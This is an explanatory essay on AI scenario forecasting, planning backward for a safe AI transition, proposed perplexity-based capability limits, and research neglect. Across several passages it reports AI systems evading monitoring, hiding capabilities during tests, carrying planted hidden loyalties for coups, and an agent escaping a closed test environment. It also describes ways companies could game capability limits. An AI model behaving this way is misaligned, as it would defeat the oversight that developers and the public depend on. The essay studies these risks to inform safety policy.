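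Their next story, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 and is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the two governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader of the announcement admired the detail but objected that the story never considers the American government taking over the AI companies, which the reader thinks it has the legal power and political motive to do. Adding detail helps a writer find gaps in the chosen story, but it is much less help in noticing alternatives the writer has left out.

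### How the two stories compare with events

*What 2026 Looks Like* has held up well. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), a post on LessWrong, graded its predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so some grades are open to dispute. For example, the grader marked as wrong the prediction that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024, but a commenter thought it was exactly right.

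Kokotajlo reviewed the whole story with Collier in 2026. He had foreseen models that write notes to themselves before answering, AI agents that check one another's work, American restrictions on chip exports to China (though he expected them two years later than they came), and 2026 as the year of the AI assistant. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by then, and more than a billion do. But he wrongly predicted that companies would train their assistants on games such as *Diplomacy*. They used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse.

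His story was most wrong about propaganda. In it, AI makes censorship and persuasion so effective that American liberals and conservatives use separate versions of the internet. Elon Musk did buy Twitter, and rival networks did appear, but AI had little to do with either. The LessWrong grader also found that technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and the same was true of the science fiction writers whose forecasts Karnofsky had graded.

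The authors of AI 2027 have graded it themselves, which is a reason for some caution, though many of the items are easy to check. The table compares some of its predictions with the results in Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and in the group's later review, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
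|---|---|
| The best AI solves 85 percent of a set of software repair tasks by mid-2025 | It solved 74.5 percent |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| Other companies are three to nine months behind the leader | The top American companies were within about two months of each other |
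| China begins to combine its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026 | There was no sign of this by August 2026 |
| By mid-2026 the leader can keep out major criminal hackers and disloyal employees | The authors judge that OpenAI and Anthropic fall short because AI agents can get past their security |

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the things they could measure were moving at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. The result depends on the averaging method, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and weighting all 15 equally raises the average to 75 percent. At that pace, a year of the story takes 16 months. By August their estimate was 70 to 90 percent. They use the estimated pace to adjust their forecasts, which makes sense only if events are following the same path more slowly.

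In November, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. They all now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

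Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding concerns only AI research. People who doubt that superintelligence is near mostly think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that AI cannot collect quickly, which the finding does not address. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. The objection is sound about superintelligence, but the story's claim that AI would speed up AI research first looks stronger than it did a few months ago.

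### Playing the story in groups

A scenario writer working alone tends to make every government and company reason in the same way. A tabletop exercise reduces this problem by having a different person play each one. The longest record of such exercises on AI comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the United States, China and leading technology companies as they compete to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist interviewed the three main facilitators about the patterns that recurred across the games.

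Teams stole AI models or research secrets in most games. Companies told governments that safety was a priority but often neglected it internally. Several teams tended to reach very powerful AI at about the same time, and the side that expected to lose often turned to military action to stop the other from using it. Agreements usually came only when governments imposed them. The facilitators say their own fear of a war over AI grew as they ran the games.

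It isn't surprising that players raced, because the designers built the game around a race. The losers' attacks are more informative because the players chose to make them. Still, people who know a war is imaginary take more risks than real leaders would, and the report relies on three people's memories rather than systematic records. Its recurring storylines are worth investigating, but how often something happened in the game is a poor guide to how likely it is in reality.

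The RAND Corporation used a shorter exercise to test governments rather than to explore the future. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and anyone could download, so pressuring one company no longer helped.

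The officials debated at length whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on its developer. Both gaps would matter in many other kinds of crisis, so finding them was more useful than any forecast about FlowGPT. The exercise had about 50 participants and a plot that the organizers chose, so it can't show how common such gaps are, but one clear case is enough to give an official something to fix.

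Researchers have also tried replacing the players with language models. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had the models take part in a Futures Wheel, an exercise that begins with a new product or event, asks what would happen next, and then asks the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. Unlike a story, the wheel follows many branches. The researchers applied it to four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead person, and a hypothetical app for arranging one's own death. For each use, thirty runs produced 86 to 110 consequences, which the researchers reduced to 27 to 47 distinct risks.

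For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the same exercise, some with AI suggestions available. Another 290 experts rated the risks named by the people and by the model. People tended to name risks that affected fewer parts of society, and for one of the uses only 24 percent of their risks were systemic (wide-reaching and able to set off further effects). But the raters judged the experts' risks more likely. Software seems well suited to extending a list of possible problems, while people still need to decide which ones deserve attention. A long chain of consequences also gives a model more chances to go wrong, so the systemic risks it finds may be wide-reaching partly because they are implausible.

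### Ten steps at 80 percent

The main objection to scenarios is arithmetical. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the steps before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11 percent.

Even if each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance, the whole scenario has only a 60 percent chance. This holds even if the steps are not independent, because each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which is how Kokotajlo writes. He agrees that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims. Some details in AI 2027 have much lower odds than 80 percent. AI 2027 had to specify goals for the misaligned AI, for instance, and Lifland recalls giving the chosen goals about a 10 or 20 percent chance.

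The calculation gives the probability of only one exact path, though, and other paths can lead to the same outcome. If ten stories, no two of which could both come true, each had a 3 percent chance and all ended in the same disaster, together they would give the disaster a 30 percent chance. Dismissing a danger because one detailed story about it is unlikely is therefore also a mistake.

Adding detail to a story lowers its probability but makes it easier to picture, and people tend to judge events they can easily picture as more likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off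 relations. The second group gave a higher estimate, even though its scenario included the same break in relations. The AI Futures Project lists this effect among the costs of writing scenarios, along with becoming attached to one version of the future.

Defenders reply that a scenario is a tool for finding problems. A story with a 1 percent chance of coming true can still lead its writer to a problem that would arise in most plausible futures. For example, an agreement to pause AI would need a way to verify compliance whether the pause began in 2028 or 2033, and whichever companies were involved. This is a good reply if writers check the problem against other scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* makes this easier by offering five very different scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can look for policies that work in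 all of them. A problem that appears in four of the five deserves attention, but that doesn't make it 80 percent likely, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of possible futures.

Many readers don't seem to use AI 2027 this way, partly because it has a year in its title and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". In November 2025 its writers added a note to the website, to prevent misunderstandings, saying that they did not know exactly when such AI would arrive. Collier says that many people, including her at times, reacted to parts of it as science fiction and asked why they should trust it. The grading encourages the same habit by treating the story as a forecast to be scored. The writers also invited rival scenarios and offered prizes for the best, which fits the defenders' account much better. The stories did help the writers, at least, to find problems, as the verification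 example shows, but most readers see only the finished story and not the versions that failed.

### Which concerns came from scenarios?

Most of the dangers in AI 2027 were already familiar to people who studied AI risk, but the story brought them to a wider audience. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance. The story also showed how the dangers were connected. For example, one theft could make it harder for a company to pause when it noticed that something was wrong.

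| Concern | Before the scenario | What the scenario contributed |
|---|---|---|
| AI that rapidly improves itself | Good, 1965 | AI 2027 publicized it |
| Misaligned AI taking control | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | AI 2027 publicized it |
| Theft of AI models | Already common in Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 publicized it and linked it to the pressure to race |
| Verifying an agreement to pause | Researchers had begun to propose methods | Writing AI 2040 showed its authors that the work had to start earlier |
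| No threshold for declaring an AI crisis | Not known to have troubled the officials | The RAND exercises exposed it |
| What companies train chatbots to say about their feelings | Tomasik and others had asked only whether programs could feel | Kokotajlo's 2021 story raised it |

The question about chatbots is the one most likely to have come from a scenario. Tomasik asked in 2014 whether programs deserve moral concern, but that is a different question from who will decide what they say about it. Kokotajlo's answer was partly right. Companies did begin with flat denials, and some have since moved away from them. But Collier thinks Anthropic did so out of conviction rather than because customers wanted it, and Kokotajlo concedes that he probably gave too much weight to the market. He also didn't foresee that people would post strange conversations with chatbots online and that companies would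 then train new models on the posts, which could make the problem worse. The question still mattered, and Suleyman's complaint about how Anthropic trains Claude to describe its moral status concerns the same question.

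## Finding the steps in a plan that nobody is responsible for

Writing AI 2040 showed that work on verifying a pause needed to start earlier, because the story required tools that did not yet exist. A planner can also look for such gaps directly. The planner describes the desired outcome, asks what would have to be in place just before it, and repeats the question for each answer until reaching things that people could start now. The planner then tries to assign each item an owner, a budget and a deadline, counting back from the date when the plan needs it. Any item without an owner is a possible neglected priority.

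The owner of a step is the person or organization that has the authority to finish it and has to answer for it if it fails. Many people can work on a step that has no owner. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody was looking for a foreign threat to targets inside the United States, because foreign intelligence agencies were watching for threats overseas and domestic agencies were waiting for signs of a threat from people already settled in the country. A chart of duties would have exposed this gap only if someone had thought to list that kind of attack.

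Unowned steps can matter more than their size suggests. Suppose a plan has seven steps and fails if any one of them fails. Six have owners and a 90 percent chance of success each, while the seventh has no owner and a 20 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.9⁶ × 0.2 ≈ 0.106, or about 11 percent.

Raising the seventh step's chance of success to 50 percent raises the whole plan's chance to 27 percent, while raising one of the other six from 90 to 95 percent raises the plan's chance only to 11.2 percent.

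Most of this advantage disappears when one step can make up for another. Suppose a company has two independent safeguards against sabotage by an AI system, and either is enough. If one works 90 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, at least one works 92 percent of the time, and improving the weaker one to 50 percent raises that only to 95 percent. Some people who work on AI risk don't believe disaster is the default, and prefer a loose collection of measures that each lower the danger. On their view, a step nobody is responsible for is much less alarming. So before treating such a step as a priority, a planner has to ask whether the plan fails without it.

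### Seven steps toward a safe transition

The table applies the procedure to one outcome, in which people build AI far more capable than themselves, keep control of it, and do not lose their say over the future to whoever owns the AI.

| Step | Who works on it in late 2026 | What still lacks an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Stop thieves from copying the best models | Each company's security staff | Inspecting every leading company, including Chinese ones, to one standard |
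| Measure what models can do | The companies, METR, the UK AI Security Institute | A measure that every company accepts |
| Find out whether a model would sabotage its developers | The companies' alignment teams and outside researchers | Deciding how much evidence is enough to go ahead |
| Slow down if safety work falls behind | OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed measures | Setting a limit, checking it and penalizing a breach |
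| Verify an agreement between countries | A small number of researchers | Building the tools on the scale a treaty would need |
| Prevent a small group from seizing power with AI | Forethought and a few other researchers, with courts and legislatures in a general way | Checking the AI systems that governments and armies use for hidden loyalties |
| Decide how people should treat AI systems | Anthropic, Eleos AI and some academics | A decision that binds every company |

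Somebody works on every one of these steps, but most of the blanks mark a lack of authority. METR, for example, can test the models that companies let it see but has no legal power to inspect anyone. A METR employee writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the organization's job is to prototype a system of third-party audits, and that anything less than complete openness about research would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI. Anthropic's rules against abusing its models bind no other developer. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, so legislators have begun to settle part of the last step, though only for their own states.

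Columns for budgets and deadlines would be nearly empty, because the companies rarely publish what they spend on each task and few of the people in the middle column have committed to a date. The gaps matter most for the slowest steps. Several people who forecast AI closely expect it to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, which would leave no time for a verification system or a security overhaul that takes three years.

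### What plans for a single company leave out

Many published plans for this transition describe what one AI company should do. In 2024 the head of a safety research group at Anthropic wrote a checklist of goals for a developer whose AI was about to pass human ability. It emphasized technical research and preventing catastrophes, and left some of the largest moral and political questions to outside institutions and consensus. One reader objected that it did so with no apparent thought about whether those institutions could handle them. This is a good objection, because in practice nobody is responsible for a step that a plan assigns to "society".

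A plan from early 2025 supposed that AI could replace a leading company's best researchers by 2027. Its two minimum goals were to prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not secretly working against its developers. The plan's main defense was software that monitors the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The highest level of security would probably take longer to reach than the two or three years available, so the company would have to choose which protections to build.

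*Planning for extreme AI risks* comes closer to working backward. It describes a hypothetical developer, Magma, that is within a few months of the frontier of AI, and considers where Magma might end up before choosing any steps. Magma expects AI to automate AI research within three years and does not know how hard safety will be. That uncertainty makes an all-out effort to shut down AI development less attractive, since this option looks best if safety is very hard.

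All these plans depend on finding out whether a model that seems aligned really is. This step has owners, staff and money, but researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was "unlikely that we'll succeed to an adequate degree in time". Having an owner therefore does not show that a step will succeed, and a difficult step with an owner may still need more help than an easy one that nobody owns.

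### Which steps can wait for better AI?

A company might deliberately leave most of the later steps blank, planning to have a superintelligence handle them once it has aligned one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) rejects this "all or nothing" view because some problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and others have solutions that are available only beforehand. For example, rivals can agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner has much less reason to agree afterwards. A blank step that aligned AI could fill later is therefore less urgent than one it could not.

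Their reason for expecting so many problems at once is an estimate of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows by a factor of about 25 a year, because running a model gets about 10 times cheaper and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for it. Suppose AI research effort equals human effort in some year, so that each counts as 1. A year later the total would be

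25 + 1.04 ≈ 26,

or 13 times the previous total of 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Thirteen times the effort doesn't mean 13 times the progress, since many experiments can't go faster, and they expect fields such as drug development to speed up less than mathematics.

To show what this would do to decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The comparison is meant to show that people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. Some of their proposed preparations would therefore have to begin early:

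- spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties
- building AI tools that help groups negotiate and make decisions, and removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using them
- designing institutions for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings and who may claim resources in space

The last item is the most likely to stay blank, because few officials would expect to be held responsible for it. But early rules could also be bad, since a government that settled the rights of digital beings now would have very little evidence about whether they feel anything.

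### Seizing power with AI

Plans for a single company are especially likely to leave out the risk that a few people will use AI to take over a country, because the company's own leaders might be among them. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that even dictators depend on supporters who can desert them. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If the army and police were machines that always obeyed their commander, this protection would disappear.

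People other than its official commanders could gain control of such a force. An insider could plant hidden instructions in the AI while building it, or an enemy could break in. A head of government could also use an automated army to stay in power illegally, and a leading AI company might become able to build its own.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups that distinguishes three dangers. AI workers and soldiers might be openly loyal to one leader instead of to the law. They might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people might have sole access to the abilities most useful for a coup, such as military planning and hacking. Each danger calls for a different step. Governments could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, auditors could search models and their training for hidden loyalties, and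 companies could make sure no small group uses the strongest systems without others knowing.

Coups are already illegal, and courts, legislatures and armies already have a duty to stop them. But that duty doesn't assign anyone to look for hidden loyalties, which takes technical skill and access to the training process. No country has yet automated its army to this degree, so there may still be time to assign that job.

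Steps can also work against one another. Giving very few people access to a model is the surest way to protect it from thieves, but it leaves fewer people who would notice if someone misused it. A planner who fills in the rows one at a time can easily miss such conflicts.

### A limit on AI needs someone to enforce it

In late 2026 AI companies began to argue publicly about one of these rows, slowing down if safety work falls behind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a way to compare companies' models. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂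 and so on up to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values of both mean better prediction. Pachocki expects AI to gain further transformative abilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A successor to the current way of monitoring models would be one sufficient advance. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and those limits could loosen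 as safety methods and human abilities improve.

A working limit on AI capability needs a measure, a threshold, someone to check compliance, a penalty and a condition for moving to the next limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. The proposal includes only a measure and a rough condition for moving on.

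Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that the measure depends on how a model splits text. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and a limit of 0.68 stops only the second. Dividing by the number of words instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such adjustments are easy.

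The objections from Anthropic are harder to meet. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes them:

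- Loss misses progress from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.
- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained as capable, at almost no cost.
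- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan wants companies to also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would catch o3, but inspectors would have more to check, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that skill during a test. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work on new models and progress in monitoring them deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

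Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity as soon as a Z appears, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet it could be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, technical auditors would have to read the company's training programs and data. They might also have to train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

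Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and leave them unused. If these methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, roughly the trend MacAskill and Moorhouse report, a ninefold improvement would build up over a two-year limit. A company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post therefore prefers to cap computing power directly. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

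Larsen and colleagues still favor even a simple version of the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that a flawed standard can improve over time and that the delay itself is useful. This seems right, but it means the lack of a judge is a bigger problem than the choice of measure. No measure will restrain a dishonest company that nobody inspects, though an honest company could work with an imperfect one. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, came "at a real competitive cost", so a company that stops alone has a reason not to stop again.

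### Have people filled the gaps on these lists?

The best evidence concerns monitoring. According to the early 2025 plan, nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitors work, and it called for every leading company to assign a full team to this. By November 2026, Pachocki was describing monitoring models' written reasoning as an established method that needed a successor. Companies have therefore largely filled the gap, but Pachocki expects the main auditing methods to keep getting less reliable as models improve, so the gap may reopen.

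MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper can't have started Anthropic's work on the treatment of AI systems. The company announced its model welfare program a month after the paper listed the rights of digital beings, but it was already supporting such work. Companies also had commercial reasons to monitor their AI agents, whether or not anyone had published a list. Showing that a list made a difference would require finding someone who took on a step because of it, and there is little public evidence of that. There is less progress to explain on verification and coups, where researchers have proposed remedies but nobody is responsible for the main jobs.

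### Assumptions, omissions and secrets

The procedure can find only gaps in the plan it starts from. The early 2025 plan assumed that governments would not act in time and that no company would accept more than about three months' delay. One reader listed what a plan built around governments would contain instead: demonstrations of dangerous abilities for officials, preparations for emergencies, and a decision about what trailing companies should do if one developer pulls far ahead. Both plans aim at the same outcome, but they have different gaps, and neither set of gaps shows which assumptions are right. A planner can reduce this problem by repeating the exercise under several assumptions and giving priority to the gaps that keep appearing.

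The choice of outcome also excludes problems. If the goal is an AI that obeys its developer, preventing the developer from seizing power doesn't appear as a step. The suffering of farmed animals would not appear in any of these plans, however carefully someone worked backward. The procedure is therefore better at finding missing parts of causes that people already accept than at finding wholly new causes.

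Someone looking for these steps can also find a gap where there is none, because outsiders see only what people publish. Before November 2026 someone might have concluded that nobody was keeping a consistent record of progress in pretraining, but OpenAI had figures going back to GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and Anthropic had its own. Kaplan says that companies rarely share this kind of data. A few private conversations will often correct such a mistake, but not when the work is classified. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. An outsider who listed the problem as a gap in 1975 would have been mistaken, but the problem was still worth working on because people outside the government couldn't use the secret work.

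## Looking for problems that no discipline or institution is rewarded for solving

GCHQ's mathematicians worked on public-key cryptography because protecting secret messages was their job, and the agency kept their results quiet for the same reason. What an organization works on depends heavily on what earns its people money, promotion or political support. A searcher can therefore start from organizations instead of from a problem or a plan:

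1. List the kinds of organization that could act, such as universities, companies, governments and foundations.
2. Ask what the people in each would gain by solving a problem, and what they would lose by trying and failing.
3. Look for harms that nobody on the list would gain by reducing.
4. Ask whether people have ignored these harms for lack of reward or for a good reason.

### Why solving a serious problem may reward nobody

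Sometimes whoever solves a problem gets only a small share of the benefits. Suppose a country with 4 percent of the world's people could spend $1 billion on a program that would prevent $10 billion in expected damage worldwide. Its own citizens would gain $400 million, so a government that counts only their gains will decline, and so will every other government of that size. Economists call such a program a public good because nobody can stop people who didn't pay from benefiting.

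The shortfall grows when most of the people who would benefit are not yet born. Bostrom points out that future generations would pay the current one enormous sums for a slightly safer world, if they could. But they can't vote, sue or buy anything, so politicians and companies lose little by leaving dangers for them.

Academics depend on other academics, usually from a single discipline, to accept their papers and give them grants and jobs. Philosophers may find work that combines philosophy and computer science too technical, and computer scientists may find it too vague.

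Competition can also discourage caution. If two companies both spend six months testing a product, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other takes its customers. So each has a reason to skip the tests whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that both test. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found that about one paper in seven discusses such races. Those papers largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and disagree mainly about whether companies and states can make agreements that hold.

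Institutions sometimes overcome these obstacles. NASA tracks asteroids, for example, although nobody makes a profit from it and the main beneficiaries may live centuries from now.

### Do reviewers penalize work between disciplines?

The obstacle in universities is the easiest to measure, because funding agencies keep records of the proposals they reject. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analyzed all 18,476 proposals submitted from 2010 to 2014 to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which covers every field from art to physics. Applicants label each proposal with one or more of 1,238 research fields and give each field a percentage. Bromham and colleagues adapted a formula that ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a place, and used it to turn the labels into a score from 0, for a single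 field, to 1, for an even split between very different fields. A project combining biology and art therefore scores higher than one combining biochemistry and genetics.

Proposals with higher scores won funding less often. If p is the chance of success, the fitted curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.355 − 0.403 × score

which gives 20.5 percent for a score of 0 and 14.7 percent for a score of 1. On average, a researcher at the broad end would need about seven applications to win a grant, and one who stayed within a single field about five. The pattern held in nearly all research fields, and it remained after the researchers allowed for the number of investigators and the type of university.

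Funding records don't show why interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, argues that reviewers from one discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a project plans to combine several. Bromham and colleagues consider this too, but they also allow that interdisciplinary proposals may be less focused or worse on average. Either way, the difference in funding rates is far too small to explain why almost nobody would work on a serious problem. Proposals that researchers never write because they expect to fail may matter more, but agencies have no record of them.

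### Counting papers

The best-known attempt to show neglect by counting papers is a bar chart that Bostrom published in 2013. It used the Scopus database and showed far fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles, Star Trek or zinc oxalate. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, a 2019 forum post, repeated the comparison with Google Scholar for work since 2018. It found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction, or 940 after adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". The count for these risks exceeded the count for dung beetles when the search also included natural threats such as supervolcanoes and left out citation-only results, but many of the extra papers had nothing to do with extinction.

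The comparison is memorable but weak evidence. Governments spend a great deal on preventing nuclear war and pandemics, and little of that work produces papers containing the words "human extinction". A count of papers also can't show how many there should be, since a topic with few answerable questions deserves few. The field studying these risks has also grown considerably in the past ten years, according to *Democratising Risk*, though it remains small.

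Asking people what they want gives better evidence that institutions' priorities differ from the public's. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, who thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources but did not rank it first. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, and people thought it would have to be around 30 percent to become the highest priority. The public would therefore endorse some of the neglect.

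Counts of AI safety papers are more useful because they show change over time. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent.

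These shares measure different things. ETO defines safety very broadly but compares it with all AI research that has an English abstract, including routine applications in other fields. Silva defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, but counts only prominent conferences. The two estimates were close in 2023, when Silva's was 1.5 percent. Most of the growth came after that.

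The overall share also hides gaps within the field. Three topics make up 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva found: working out what happens inside a model, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, concern scheming by AI systems, ways to control untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. Nearly 94 percent of the safety papers rely on automated measurements. Bostrom warned in 2013 that new money for existential risk might flow to whatever established disciplines could study with familiar methods, and the pattern in these papers looks like a mild case of that. But companies and nonprofits publish much of their work on scheming and control themselves, so the count reflects what conferences accept better than what the field does.

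Silva is mainly concerned that only eight of the safety papers mention race in their abstracts and none names Black communities. This follows partly from the definitions, which assign most work on bias to AI ethics, the study of harms that AI systems do to people and groups. But some harms fall between the two fields. Several papers found that software for removing toxic language works badly for speakers of African American English. The software is a safety measure, but the researchers presented the harm as an ethics problem. Few researchers are well placed to notice such cases. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that only 609 of 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics, or 9.5 percent, used the vocabulary of both.

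### Why AI alignment had no academic home

In the 2000s, computer scientists had the skills to study AI alignment but little reason to. They won jobs by proving theorems or writing programs that beat earlier ones on a test, and nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligence. They also remembered that funders had cut support after earlier researchers made grand promises, so talk of human-level AI could damage a reputation. Philosophers didn't need experiments, but they wrote for other philosophers. The few who worked on machine ethics mostly asked which moral theory a robot should follow or whether a machine could be a moral agent. They saw getting a learning system to reliably adopt any goal as an engineering question.

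The people who took up alignment depended less on either discipline. Yudkowsky had no degree and no academic career to protect, and donors funded his institute from 2000. Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but a private donor helped fund the institute he started there in 2005.

Computer scientists had considered AI safety by 2009, when a panel of the field's main professional association in the United States met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the long-term future of AI. Its members were generally skeptical of an intelligence explosion, but they recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems. The recommendation did not change what researchers were hired for, and in 2020, by Silva's count, only 34 of the 6,946 papers at the leading conferences were about safety.

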